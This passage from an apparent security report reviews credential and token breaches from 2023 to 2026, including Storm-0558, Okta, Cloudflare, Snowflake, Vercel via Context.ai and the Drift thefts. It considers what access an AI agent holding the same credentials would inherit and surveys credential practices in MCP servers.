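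The theft from Odido, a Dutch telecom company, is much better established. Dutch authorities confirmed that a hacker called a customer support agent, captured the agent's credentials on a phishing page, and stole the personal information of more than six million people. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, calls it one of the largest data thefts in the country's history. The breach happened earlier in 2026, and in September the police released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping someone would recognize it. A support agent may have access to only a few systems, but one of them can hold a record for every customer.

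Huntress, a security company, watched attackers reuse stolen Microsoft 365 login tokens between July 14 and September 22. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the victims had already completed a genuine login, including the second factor, so the attackers only had to present the resulting token. More than 200,000 attempts produced 497 successful logins. The 97 compromised accounts were spread across 79 organizations, so at least 61 organizations had exactly one account compromised.

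Revoking the stolen token would not have been enough in many of these cases. The attackers registered 48 fake devices in victims' directories, where a device stays until someone deletes it. In at least 19 organizations, they replaced the employee's second factor with their own within three hours of the first login. Huntress's count covers only what one company saw, and calculating a rate would require the number of accounts Huntress was watching.

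In another campaign, an attacker used stolen application secrets, the credentials software uses to sign in, for Microsoft's identity provider. The attacker tried 45 application registrations at about 18 organizations and signed in with at least 33 of the registrations. *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attacker got into 27 organizations. That is more than 18 because some of the secrets belonged to managed service providers, firms that run IT for other companies, and also gave access to their clients' systems. The attacker downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items. Researchers at the security company Todyl, who discovered the campaign, said the attempts were ongoing in early November.

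### Forged tokens

A stolen signing key can do much more damage than a stolen login, which opens only one person's applications. Whoever holds the key can sign a token in anyone's name, without needing a password or being prompted for a second factor.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators connect to the Chinese government, forged tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 organizations. The key should have worked only for consumer email, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no system to alert the responsible teams to the age of active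 keys.

Because of a separate fault, some applications, including mail, accepted the old consumer key for business and government accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. The Board said that the key and this flaw together let the group open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

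The group used a small part of that reach. Microsoft identified 22 affected organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The group accessed the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The breach may have started earlier than Microsoft estimated, because the estimate relied on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days.

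The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on June 15, through a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24 and, by June 27, had cleared stored data in other systems so that tokens forged with the key would stop working. The group returned to phishing almost immediately, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

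How the group got the key is still unknown. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized that it had found no such file containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft also suspects a connection to a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group entered its corporate network by replaying a token taken from an engineer's compromised device, but it has produced no specific evidence of this.

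The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This supports the engineer's reply that such failures lie more in how companies apply the standards than in the standards themselves. Microsoft left an old key in service, and its software accepted that key in the wrong place. But because Microsoft signs tokens for a large part of the world's offices, this ordinary maintenance failure led to a breach at 22 organizations that had made no mistake of their own.

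In the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, attackers already inside some victims' networks stole those organizations' own signing keys and forged SAML assertions with them.

### A flaw that nobody is known to have used

In July 2025 Dirk-Jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a weakness with an even wider potential reach in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. It would have let him act as any user, including the top administrators, in any other organization's Entra directory. According to Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025), an attacker could also have created new identities there, given them any permission, and extended the access to Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud.

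This was a security flaw, not a breach. Mollema reported it to Microsoft on July 14, the day he found it. Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days and added further protections on August 6, according to a timeline in The Stack. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-55241*, rates the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation there only as a proof of concept.

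Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. Customers could not easily check this themselves, because Mollema found that his test actions produced no logs in the organization he was entering. The absence of known victims therefore rests mostly on Microsoft's own search. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them during that time. The flaw is strong evidence of how much one identity provider can expose, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

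### Okta's support system and the credentials Cloudflare missed

Okta's 2023 breach started with a service account whose username and password had been saved in an employee's personal Google account. The employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), considers a compromise of that Google account or of a personal device the most likely way the password leaked.

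The account could view and update customer support cases. Customers with a login problem may send Okta a recording of their browser's traffic, called a HAR file, and some of these files contained session tokens that still worked. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, the intruder had access to files from 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total, and used tokens from the files to take over sessions at five of them. In the reach calculation, the account gave direct access to one system and, through credentials stored there, indirect access to five other companies.

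The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, one day after the intrusion began. Okta's investigators at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, and they searched logs that recorded only some kinds of file access. They found the service account on October 16, using an IP address from another customer, BeyondTrust. The next day they disabled the account and began revoking the tokens in the stolen files.

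The number of people affected later grew. *Okta Hack*, a summary on a personal website that links to the journalist Brian Krebs's reporting, says that the intruder also obtained the names and email addresses of all of Okta's support customers, and details such as phone numbers for about 3% of users. Most of these contacts are IT staff, whom an attacker might phone next.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, was one of the five. On October 18 it discovered that someone had used a token stolen at Okta to enter Cloudflare's Okta system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company contained the attack before it affected any customer's information. Cloudflare then had to replace thousands of leaked credentials. It missed four, an access token and three service accounts, because staff wrongly believed they were no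 longer used.

A month later an intruder tried those four credentials. They gave access to Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database, source code system and a separate cloud environment with no customer data, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. One of the service accounts belonged to Smartsheet, an outside application, and had administrator rights in the bug database. The intruder used those rights to create what looked like an ordinary employee account, as a way back in if Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account.

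| Cloudflare system | Items the intruder opened | Items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bug database | 36 tickets | 2,059,357 |
| Internal wiki | 202 pages | 194,100 |
| Source code | 120 repositories | 11,904 |

The intruder was selective and was looking for more credentials. The searches were for words such as "secret" and "token", and the repositories were mostly about backups, remote access and how Cloudflare's network and logins work. A few repositories contained encrypted secrets, which the company replaced.

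The intruder also tried to enter Cloudflare's Okta system, its customer dashboard and a server in a Brazilian data center that had not yet opened. All of these attempts failed, which Cloudflare credits to its access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys. The intrusion lasted from November 14 to 24. An automated alert exposed it on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, and security staff disabled the account 35 minutes later. CrowdStrike, an outside forensic firm, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

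Four forgotten credentials exposed some of Cloudflare's source code and internal documents, but no customer data. The response was a greater burden than the loss. Engineers replaced over 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and continued the emergency effort until January 5. A company that can't be sure what an attacker reached with a credential may have to treat everything as exposed.

In several other breaches in late 2026, attackers reached an identity or password company but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get its customers' logins. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (WorkOS, 2026) describes unauthorized access to a sales tool at WorkOS, which sells single sign-on software. The tool held business contacts and summaries of customer conversations. WorkOS found no evidence that anyone had reached its production services, though its investigation was still open. In November,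 Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* that a breach had exposed administrators' email addresses and descriptive data about organizations that use Entra. The data stolen in both breaches is useful for phishing, which is how many of the sign-on thefts began.

The 1Password breach the same month shows that a credential can give wide access without being a sign-on account. An outsider took over one employee's login at GitHub, where the company keeps its source code. *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the intruder used it to put malicious code on the company's servers, download customer records, copy private source code and break into the system that builds and releases its software. The company has replaced the credentials stored in that build system. It says the intruder never reached the encrypted vaults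 where customers keep their passwords. The vaults' protection did not depend on who could log in to the company's systems, because 1Password does not keep a copy of the account password or secret key that customers use to unlock them.

### What happened without central sign-on

The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a service in which companies store and analyze large amounts of data, are a good argument against giving every application its own login, although the cases above, taken alone, would support doing so.

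The attackers logged in to Snowflake accounts with customers' usernames and passwords. Mandiant traced every incident it handled in the campaign to stolen customer credentials, most of which came from malware that collects saved passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. The attackers targeted accounts without a second factor, as iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reported, so a password was enough. Some of the passwords had not been changed for several years.

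Mandiant and Snowflake notified 165 organizations that they might have been exposed. That number is an upper limit, not a count of confirmed thefts. CyberScoop dates the earliest known activity to April 14, 2024. By May 14, Mandiant had identified several affected customers, and Snowflake later announced that it was developing a plan to require a second factor.

Central sign-on is meant to prevent this kind of theft, since it leaves no separate Snowflake password for malware to collect and lets the company require a second factor. Mandiant evidently still favors it, even after thefts of sign-on accounts. In its January 2026 guidance on those thefts, Mandiant advises companies to limit the use of local accounts outside the central identity provider and to make the central login harder to phish by using security keys or passkeys.

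However, single sign-on doesn't protect an application if the company leaves the old passwords working, because an attacker can log in with one of those instead. A second factor would have stopped an attacker with a years-old Snowflake password, but it did not stop the attackers Huntress investigated, who stole tokens after the victims had used it. The Snowflake cases also show that separate accounts don't always keep losses small. Because companies copy records from many systems into a data warehouse for analysts to use together, one separate password there can expose more data than a shared login to several applications.

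We can't tell from these cases whether centralization reduced or increased the total damage in these years. The 165 organizations in the Snowflake campaign were possibly exposed, while the dozens in the BlackFile campaign were targets, so the two numbers are hardly comparable. A central login with a phishing-resistant second factor would probably have stopped most of the Snowflake thefts and kept many of the January phone calls from succeeding, but it would have done nothing about a stolen signing key.

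### What an agent with the same credential would have inherited

People, not AI agents acting for the victims, carried out all of these intrusions. They stole credentials and used them, often with ordinary scripts. The security researcher Troy Hunt wrote of the Odido theft, "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." The WorkOS attackers used an AI-assisted hacking framework, but it was their own tool.

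These breaches matter for agents because a bearer credential gives the same access to anyone who holds it. Several of the stolen credentials are also ones that a company might reasonably give an agent.

| Credential | A job an agent might do with it | What else the agent would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's logged-in session | Office work in a web browser | The employee's access to every application behind the login |
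| Okta's support service account | Summarizing support cases | Other companies' session tokens, in attached files |
| Smartsheet's account at Cloudflare | Updating bug tickets | Administrator rights in the bug database |
| A Snowflake password | Answering questions about sales data | Everything else the account can read |

The first row needs a qualification because the sales manager's assistant would inherit less access than the January callers stole. It can't use its OAuth tokens to open the HR system or register a new phone as her second factor. An agent that operates her browser while she is logged in comes much closer to the callers' access, since the applications behind her login receive requests from a valid session and respond as they would to her.

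The Storm-0558 case illustrates a risk in the systems agents depend on, because an application that accepts tokens forged in an employee's name will also accept tokens forged in an agent's name. The case has little bearing on the authority agents inherit, since no sensible company would give an agent a signing key.

Okta's service account is the strongest evidence that careful permissions may not be enough. Smartsheet's administrator rights were probably more than its work required, and a review might have removed them. But an agent that summarizes support cases has to be able to read them. An administrator who checked its permissions against its job would have found them correct, and the agent could still have read the files that customers had attached themselves, including the tokens that gave access to five other companies.

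## Breaches through connected applications and service accounts

The callers of January 2026 had to deceive employees one at a time. A thief can steal an AI agent's tokens without contacting any employee, because the company that makes the agent often stores the tokens on its own servers. The thief can then use a stolen token to open an employee's mail or files without a second authentication factor.

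In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a breach that began with a stolen token. The token belonged to an AI agent product that a Vercel employee had signed up for. Vercel and the product's maker, Context.ai, have both published accounts, so the attack path is fairly well documented, although each company has a reason to stress the other's part in it.

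### From one employee's agent to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. People used AI agents in the suite to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also let the agents act in their other applications through a connection service run by another company. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

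The employee had signed up for a self-serve consumer product from Context.ai. Vercel itself was not a customer, so its security staff probably had no purchase to review. Context.ai also says that Vercel's own OAuth settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions in Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides its mail and file storage. Vercel doesn't discuss those settings in its bulletin.

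In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, from information Vercel provided and its own further investigation, that the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens.

Shutting down the servers did not invalidate the copied tokens. Google keeps the record of which apps have been granted access to a Google account, so a copied token can keep working after the product it was made for has closed. Context.ai's statement gives no date on which anyone revoked the tokens.

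According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it reached the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker got into a Vercel environment and moved through the company's systems to customers' environment variables, which are named settings that a website reads when it runs. These often include API keys and database passwords.

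Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker obtained variables without that mark. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all stored variables, but the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt the unmarked ones.

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular free toolkit for building websites. If the attacker had put malicious code in it, that code could have spread to companies that don't use Vercel's hosting. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. Vercel has not reported the theft of any variable marked as sensitive. Context.ai says its business product, which runs on customers' own systems, was unaffected.

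Vercel's bulletin gives no total for the customers affected. It first reported a "limited subset", then a small number of additional accounts after a wider search of the logs. That search also found a few customer accounts that had been compromised separately, apparently not through Vercel. The company closed the incident on October 16, almost six months after disclosing it.

Vercel's customers remain at risk even after Vercel closes the incident, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it. Vercel warned that deleting a project, or even the whole account, would not remove the risk. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500. This is a general estimate, not a count of what the attacker took, and some variables hold nothing secret. Still, by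 the reach calculation, one employee's experiment with an office agent put at risk the databases of companies that had no dealings with Context.ai.

Trend Micro notes that nobody has disclosed how the attacker got from the employee's Google Workspace account into Vercel's internal systems. It mentions single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, and another connected tool as possibilities. Context.ai and Vercel also describe the Workspace access differently. Context.ai writes that the intruder used a token to access Vercel's Google Workspace, while Vercel writes that the attacker took over the employee's account. A token with permission to read mail and files doesn't normally let its holder log in elsewhere as the employee.

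If the attacker found a password in an old email, Vercel could have limited what the token gave access to by removing stored secrets. If the Workspace account opened the Vercel account through single sign-on, there was no stray secret to remove, because the attacker got in through the login system itself.

### What outside accounts add

Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, traces the breach further back than either statement. According to CyberScoop, it found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee searched for ways to cheat in the game Roblox. The stolen records included Context.ai's support account. Hudson Rock thinks that account probably helped the attacker get into Vercel's systems, according to The Hacker News (2026). If so, the employee's token would be only part of the explanation.

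Neither company's statement mentions the malware or the support account. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin as a source, but the April 19 statement doesn't support that. Trend Micro's first version also dated the original compromise to June 2024, 22 months before the disclosure, and described a platform-wide exposure of customers' secrets. Its April 21 correction moved the date to February 2026 and limited the exposure to teams whose access the attacker had compromised.

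A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on April 10 about a leaked API key, which he said had never existed outside Vercel. If he is right, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew. Someone also offered data supposedly from Vercel for sale on a crime forum, claiming a connection to the ShinyHunters gang. Known members of the gang denied involvement, and nobody has verified the data.

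Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the attackers moved so fast and understood Vercel so well. A skilled person with good scripts might look the same to an outside observer. Rauch later said the attacker had been active well beyond Context.ai, spreading malware to collect valuable tokens, as reported in TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'*.

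Neither company suggests that an AI agent did anything wrong. But Context.ai's product gave an employee a motive to grant access to everything, because an agent that acts across applications is more useful when it can open more of them. The product also held many people's tokens in one place. Vercel believes the compromise of the product's Google connection may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations, but only Vercel's losses are publicly known in any detail.

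Other agent products hold credentials in the same way. In October 2026, OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, said that a breach of its web console may have exposed AI service keys belonging to 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

Eight months before the Vercel breach, in which one token led deep into the company, an intruder used a store of tokens to gain shallower access to hundreds of companies.

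Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Businesses can connect Drift to other systems, and its integration guide listed 58 of them. The most important was Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Salesloft kept the OAuth tokens for these connections in Drift's cloud environment.

Security notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarize Mandiant's investigation. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded some of the company's source code. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. The notices don't explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

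From August 8 to August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. They believe collecting credentials was the intruder's main purpose. The stolen records included support cases, where customers describe technical problems and sometimes paste in a password or key. Okta's customers had similarly attached files containing working session tokens.

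A Google Cloud spokesperson told AJC (2025), the Atlanta newspaper, that the stolen data certainly contained victims' secrets. In late August 2025, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The thefts therefore show an attempt to gain further access through stored credentials, but they are not good evidence that it succeeded.

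Google estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact, and Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". The true total is presumably between 22 and Google's estimate, since some of the 700 may have lost no data and some companies that did may not have announced it.

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) also applies the figure more broadly, giving up to 700 victims for a campaign of about a year that included the Drift thefts and several others. It attributes the whole campaign to ShinyHunters. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, Austin Larsen, the Google analyst behind the original estimate, had seen no compelling evidence that ShinyHunters or any other known group was responsible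 for the Drift thefts.

### Why some Drift customers lost less

What each customer stood to lose depended largely on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, so its customer data was at much less risk. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce database was untouched but that a connection called Drift Email had exposed one employee's mailbox. Larsen and colleagues report that in Google Workspace, the intruder could open only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

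This is about as close as breach reports come to a controlled comparison, because the intruder, the vendor and the few weeks involved were the same. The evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, but it supports the view that granting an application less access reduces the loss from a breach. A Drift customer who had connected one mailbox risked only that mailbox, while the Vercel employee had granted broader access by clicking "Allow All".

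Connections left in place after a customer stopped using Drift were also a risk. Mandiant identified one victim that may have been a former Drift customer, though it had not confirmed this when CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* appeared. If so, the victim had stopped using the product without ending its access. Secureworks, a security company that Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

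During the Snowflake thefts of 2024, Salesloft assured its customers that its staff could log in to Snowflake only through single sign-on with a second factor. This requirement protected staff logins but not the tokens that Drift's software used.

### How the tokens were canceled

Salesloft announced on August 19, 2025 that it had detected a security problem in Drift. By the next day, it and Salesforce had revoked every token that gave Drift access to Salesforce, and Google says the thefts from Salesforce then stopped. Salesloft told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce.

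That was wrong. On August 28 Google confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. Revoking the Salesforce tokens on August 20 had not affected the mail tokens, because each service keeps its own record of grants.

API keys were harder still to revoke. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys they managed themselves had to cancel the old key inside each application. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, with some connections still missing.

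A shared store of tokens involves the same trade-off as single sign-on, but across companies instead of applications. To use invented numbers again, suppose 700 companies each run their own copy of a chat agent, with an independent 2% chance per year of losing its tokens. On average, 700 × 0.02 = 14 companies lose tokens each year, and in most years the number is between about 7 and 21. If one vendor instead stores all 700 companies' tokens and has the same 2% chance per year of having them all stolen, the average is still 14 companies per year, but all 700 lose their tokens together in about one year out of 50, and no company loses any in the rest.

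The vendor's real risk could be higher than 2% because its store attracts more thieves, or lower because the vendor can afford better security than most of its customers. The vendor also has an advantage after a theft. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel hundreds of connections within a day or so of detecting the problem, whereas with 700 separate copies, each company would have had to notice its own theft.

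### Gainsight, Anodot and Klue

Salesforce cut off another vendor, Gainsight, three months later. Companies use Gainsight's software to keep track of their existing customers, and the software exchanges data with Salesforce. In November 2025, Salesforce found unusual activity in Gainsight's applications that might have let someone read certain customers' data. Salesforce revoked all of Gainsight's tokens at once and removed the applications from its store, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025).

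Salesforce initially gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and later a longer one. Gainsight's chief executive said he knew of only "a handful" whose data had been affected, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*. ShinyHunters, which claimed responsibility, would benefit from making the theft seem much more serious, so its account deserves little weight without confirmation.

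It is uncertain what happened inside Gainsight. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025), Gainsight's running updates for customers, reports that Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in the logs of Gainsight's main product, and that CrowdStrike found none in its other products. But Gainsight had already told customers that its logs would not be much use for analyzing the suspicious activity and that Salesforce's logs were the authoritative record, so these findings are less reassuring than they sound.

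Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift thefts, according to BeyondMachines, a security news digest. Credentials stolen in August could have helped an attacker in November, but neither Gainsight nor Salesforce has confirmed a connection.

The updates give more detail about the disruption that revocation caused. HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk, which make other business software, also suspended their connections to Gainsight. Google disabled Gainsight's OAuth clients as a precaution, so customers could no longer log in to Gainsight with Google accounts. Salesforce allowed the main product to reconnect around December 10, about three weeks after cutting it off, and the other companies followed later that month. Gainsight also deactivated connections to Amazon storage that still used keys from before January 2025. In January 2026 it told some customers to replace keys for more than a dozen other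 services.

Another case, in April 2026, involved Anodot, an analytics company whose software looks for anomalies in business data. *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026) dates outages in Anodot's connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services to April 4. On April 7, press reports said thieves had used tokens stolen from Anodot to enter more than a dozen customers' systems.

Snowflake confirmed unusual activity in a small number of customer accounts and connected it to a third-party integration, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*. The security news site teiss still described the incident at Anodot as "alleged". It also reported that someone had tried to use the tokens to take data from Salesforce but was blocked before getting any.

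The clearest confirmation came from a customer, the video company Vimeo, which attributed a theft of its data to the Anodot breach. Vimeo said the data was mostly technical information, video titles and descriptive data, with some email addresses (ThaiCERT, *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data*, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) puts the number of affected users at about 119,000.

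A second factor on employees' Snowflake accounts, the remedy for the 2024 thefts, does not close the route through Anodot's software.

In June 2026 the same thing happened to Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that an intruder got into the systems that connect Klue to other applications, and from there into customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reports that at least five security companies confirmed the breach had affected them. One was Huntress, which later tracked the reuse of stolen Microsoft 365 tokens.

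### Microsoft's old test application

A company can create the same kind of exposure without an outside vendor. On January 12, 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard was reading its corporate email. The US and British governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* report traces the intrusion to an old account in a test environment. The account had no second factor, and the attackers guessed its password by trying common ones against a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being locked out. They used the account to take control of an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They then used that application to give mailbox access to new applications they had created. They read the mail of some senior leaders, among others, according to Infosecurity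 Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024).

This was an application permission rather than a delegated one, so the group was not limited to what any one employee could open. Microsoft also notes that attackers who misuse OAuth applications can keep their access after losing the account they started with, so changing the test account's password would not have been enough to shut the group out.

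Microsoft says its current rules would require a second factor on such an account, which addresses how the group got in. Its report doesn't explain why a test application still had access to the corporate environment. That may be the most relevant part of the case for agents, because companies are now trying out many of them, and a pilot that someone sets up with broad permissions and then forgets would look much like this application.

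### Who noticed

| Case | Where the access came from | Who detected the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, 2026 | Tokens stored at Context.ai | Vercel, which then informed Context.ai |
| Drift, 2025 | Tokens stored at Salesloft | Salesloft, 11 days after the thefts began |
| Gainsight, 2025 | Gainsight's connection to Salesforce; details unclear | Salesforce |
| Anodot, 2026 | Tokens reportedly stolen from Anodot | Snowflake saw unusual activity |
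| Midnight Blizzard, 2024 | Microsoft's own test application | Microsoft, in its mail-access logs |

A vendor cannot easily see someone misusing its stolen tokens, because a thief who has copied a token can send requests straight to Salesforce or Google, bypassing the vendor's servers. The vendor might detect the original break-in, as Context.ai did in March, and still not know what the thief is doing elsewhere. This explains why Gainsight sent its customers to Salesforce's logs.

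The service that receives the requests sees them, but they arrive with a valid token from an application the customer approved. According to SC Media's summary of the Salesforce campaign, the attackers' activity appeared normal because they used ordinary interfaces. Microsoft has since added closer monitoring of connected applications to one of its security products.

Someone who compared the requests made with stolen Drift tokens to Drift's usual behavior would have had reason to worry, because the thief connected from different internet addresses and exported data in bulk. Salesloft published a list of the addresses that Drift's genuine traffic comes from and told customers to treat any other successful connection with a Drift token as suspicious. Midnight Blizzard was harder to spot this way because it sent its traffic through a changing set of home internet connections. Microsoft relied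 on its logs and its knowledge of the group's habits.

AI agents behave less predictably, which would probably make such comparisons harder. An office agent might summarize one email in the morning and go through a thousand contracts in the afternoon, both at its user's request. A thief who used the agent's token to go through the same contracts could look much like the agent.

The cases also differ in how much a company could have done to prevent them. Vercel could apparently have stopped its employee from granting those permissions, and Microsoft could have deleted the test application. Many of the companies in the Drift thefts had deliberately connected a sales tool to their sales database, which is what the tool was for. They could have kept passwords out of their support cases, but the customer records would still have been exposed for as long as the tokens worked.

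## Measurements and surveys of credentials, permissions and oversight

The breaches at Okta, Vercel and Drift's customers depended on ordinary conditions, such as keys that nobody had replaced, passwords pasted into support cases, and accounts with more access than necessary. Security firms have tried to measure how common these conditions are by counting some directly, in public code or their own customers' systems, and surveying managers about others. Nearly all of these firms sell products to fix the problems they measure, and several of their headline claims are broader than the figures behind them.

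### Credentials that MCP servers ask for

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, studied open-source MCP servers for the security company Astrix. GitHub's search interface returns only the first 1,000 results for any query, so the team ran many narrow searches, sorted the results by popularity and collected 5,205 code repositories. The team then used a language model to determine from each project's README (its instructions for users) whether the project was a real MCP server, what kind of credential it needed and how the user supplied it.

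By this count, 88% of servers need a credential. About 53% use static credentials, such as API keys or personal access tokens, which a user creates once and pastes in. Only 8.5% use OAuth. The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%. Even if all of those servers used OAuth, its share would reach only about 35%, still well below that of static credentials.

About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages presumably describe some 3,600 servers rather than 5,205. Skverer also warns that the model probably got some of the yes-or-no answers behind the 88% wrong. A README can't show how often users replace their keys, so calling these credentials "rarely rotated" is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

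The study counts each project once, regardless of how many people or companies use it. It also leaves out servers whose code is private, which probably include many of the hosted servers that large software companies run. The study therefore shows what open-source developers build, but not whether half of all working agents use static keys.

Among servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. Skverer treats this as a weakness, but under the MCP specification, servers on a user's own machine should get credentials that way. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes the same pattern in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. One reason, it says, is that some of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth.

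The count dates from October 2025, before the current MCP specification, but *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026 and gave the sample as 5,205 servers. Skverer's team also tried to find out which servers separate harmless tools from sensitive ones, such as reading from writing. The model could not determine this from the READMEs, and the team left the question for future analysis of the code. The study therefore shows how agents log in but provides almost no information about how much access they get.

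### Secrets in public code and private chats

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts credentials, or "secrets", that people have published by mistake in public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. The company found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The increase came mainly from a 42.7% rise in the number of public commits, as the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

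Of these secrets, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP. When GitGuardian tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) worked. About a third of the working ones were keys for three web search and scraping services, Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search. Someone who stole one could run up a bill but would find few company records. Another 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which can include the username and password, and one of those might expose the records of every customer a company has. The total counts both kinds equally, and it doesn't show what share of MCP configuration files contain a secret.

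Setup guides are partly responsible. GitGuardian found that the instructions for popular MCP servers tell users to put keys directly into the configuration file, which developers then often save with their code.

Coding agents may have added to the problem for a time. In 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. By December, the rate for Claude Code commits matched the rate for commits by people alone.

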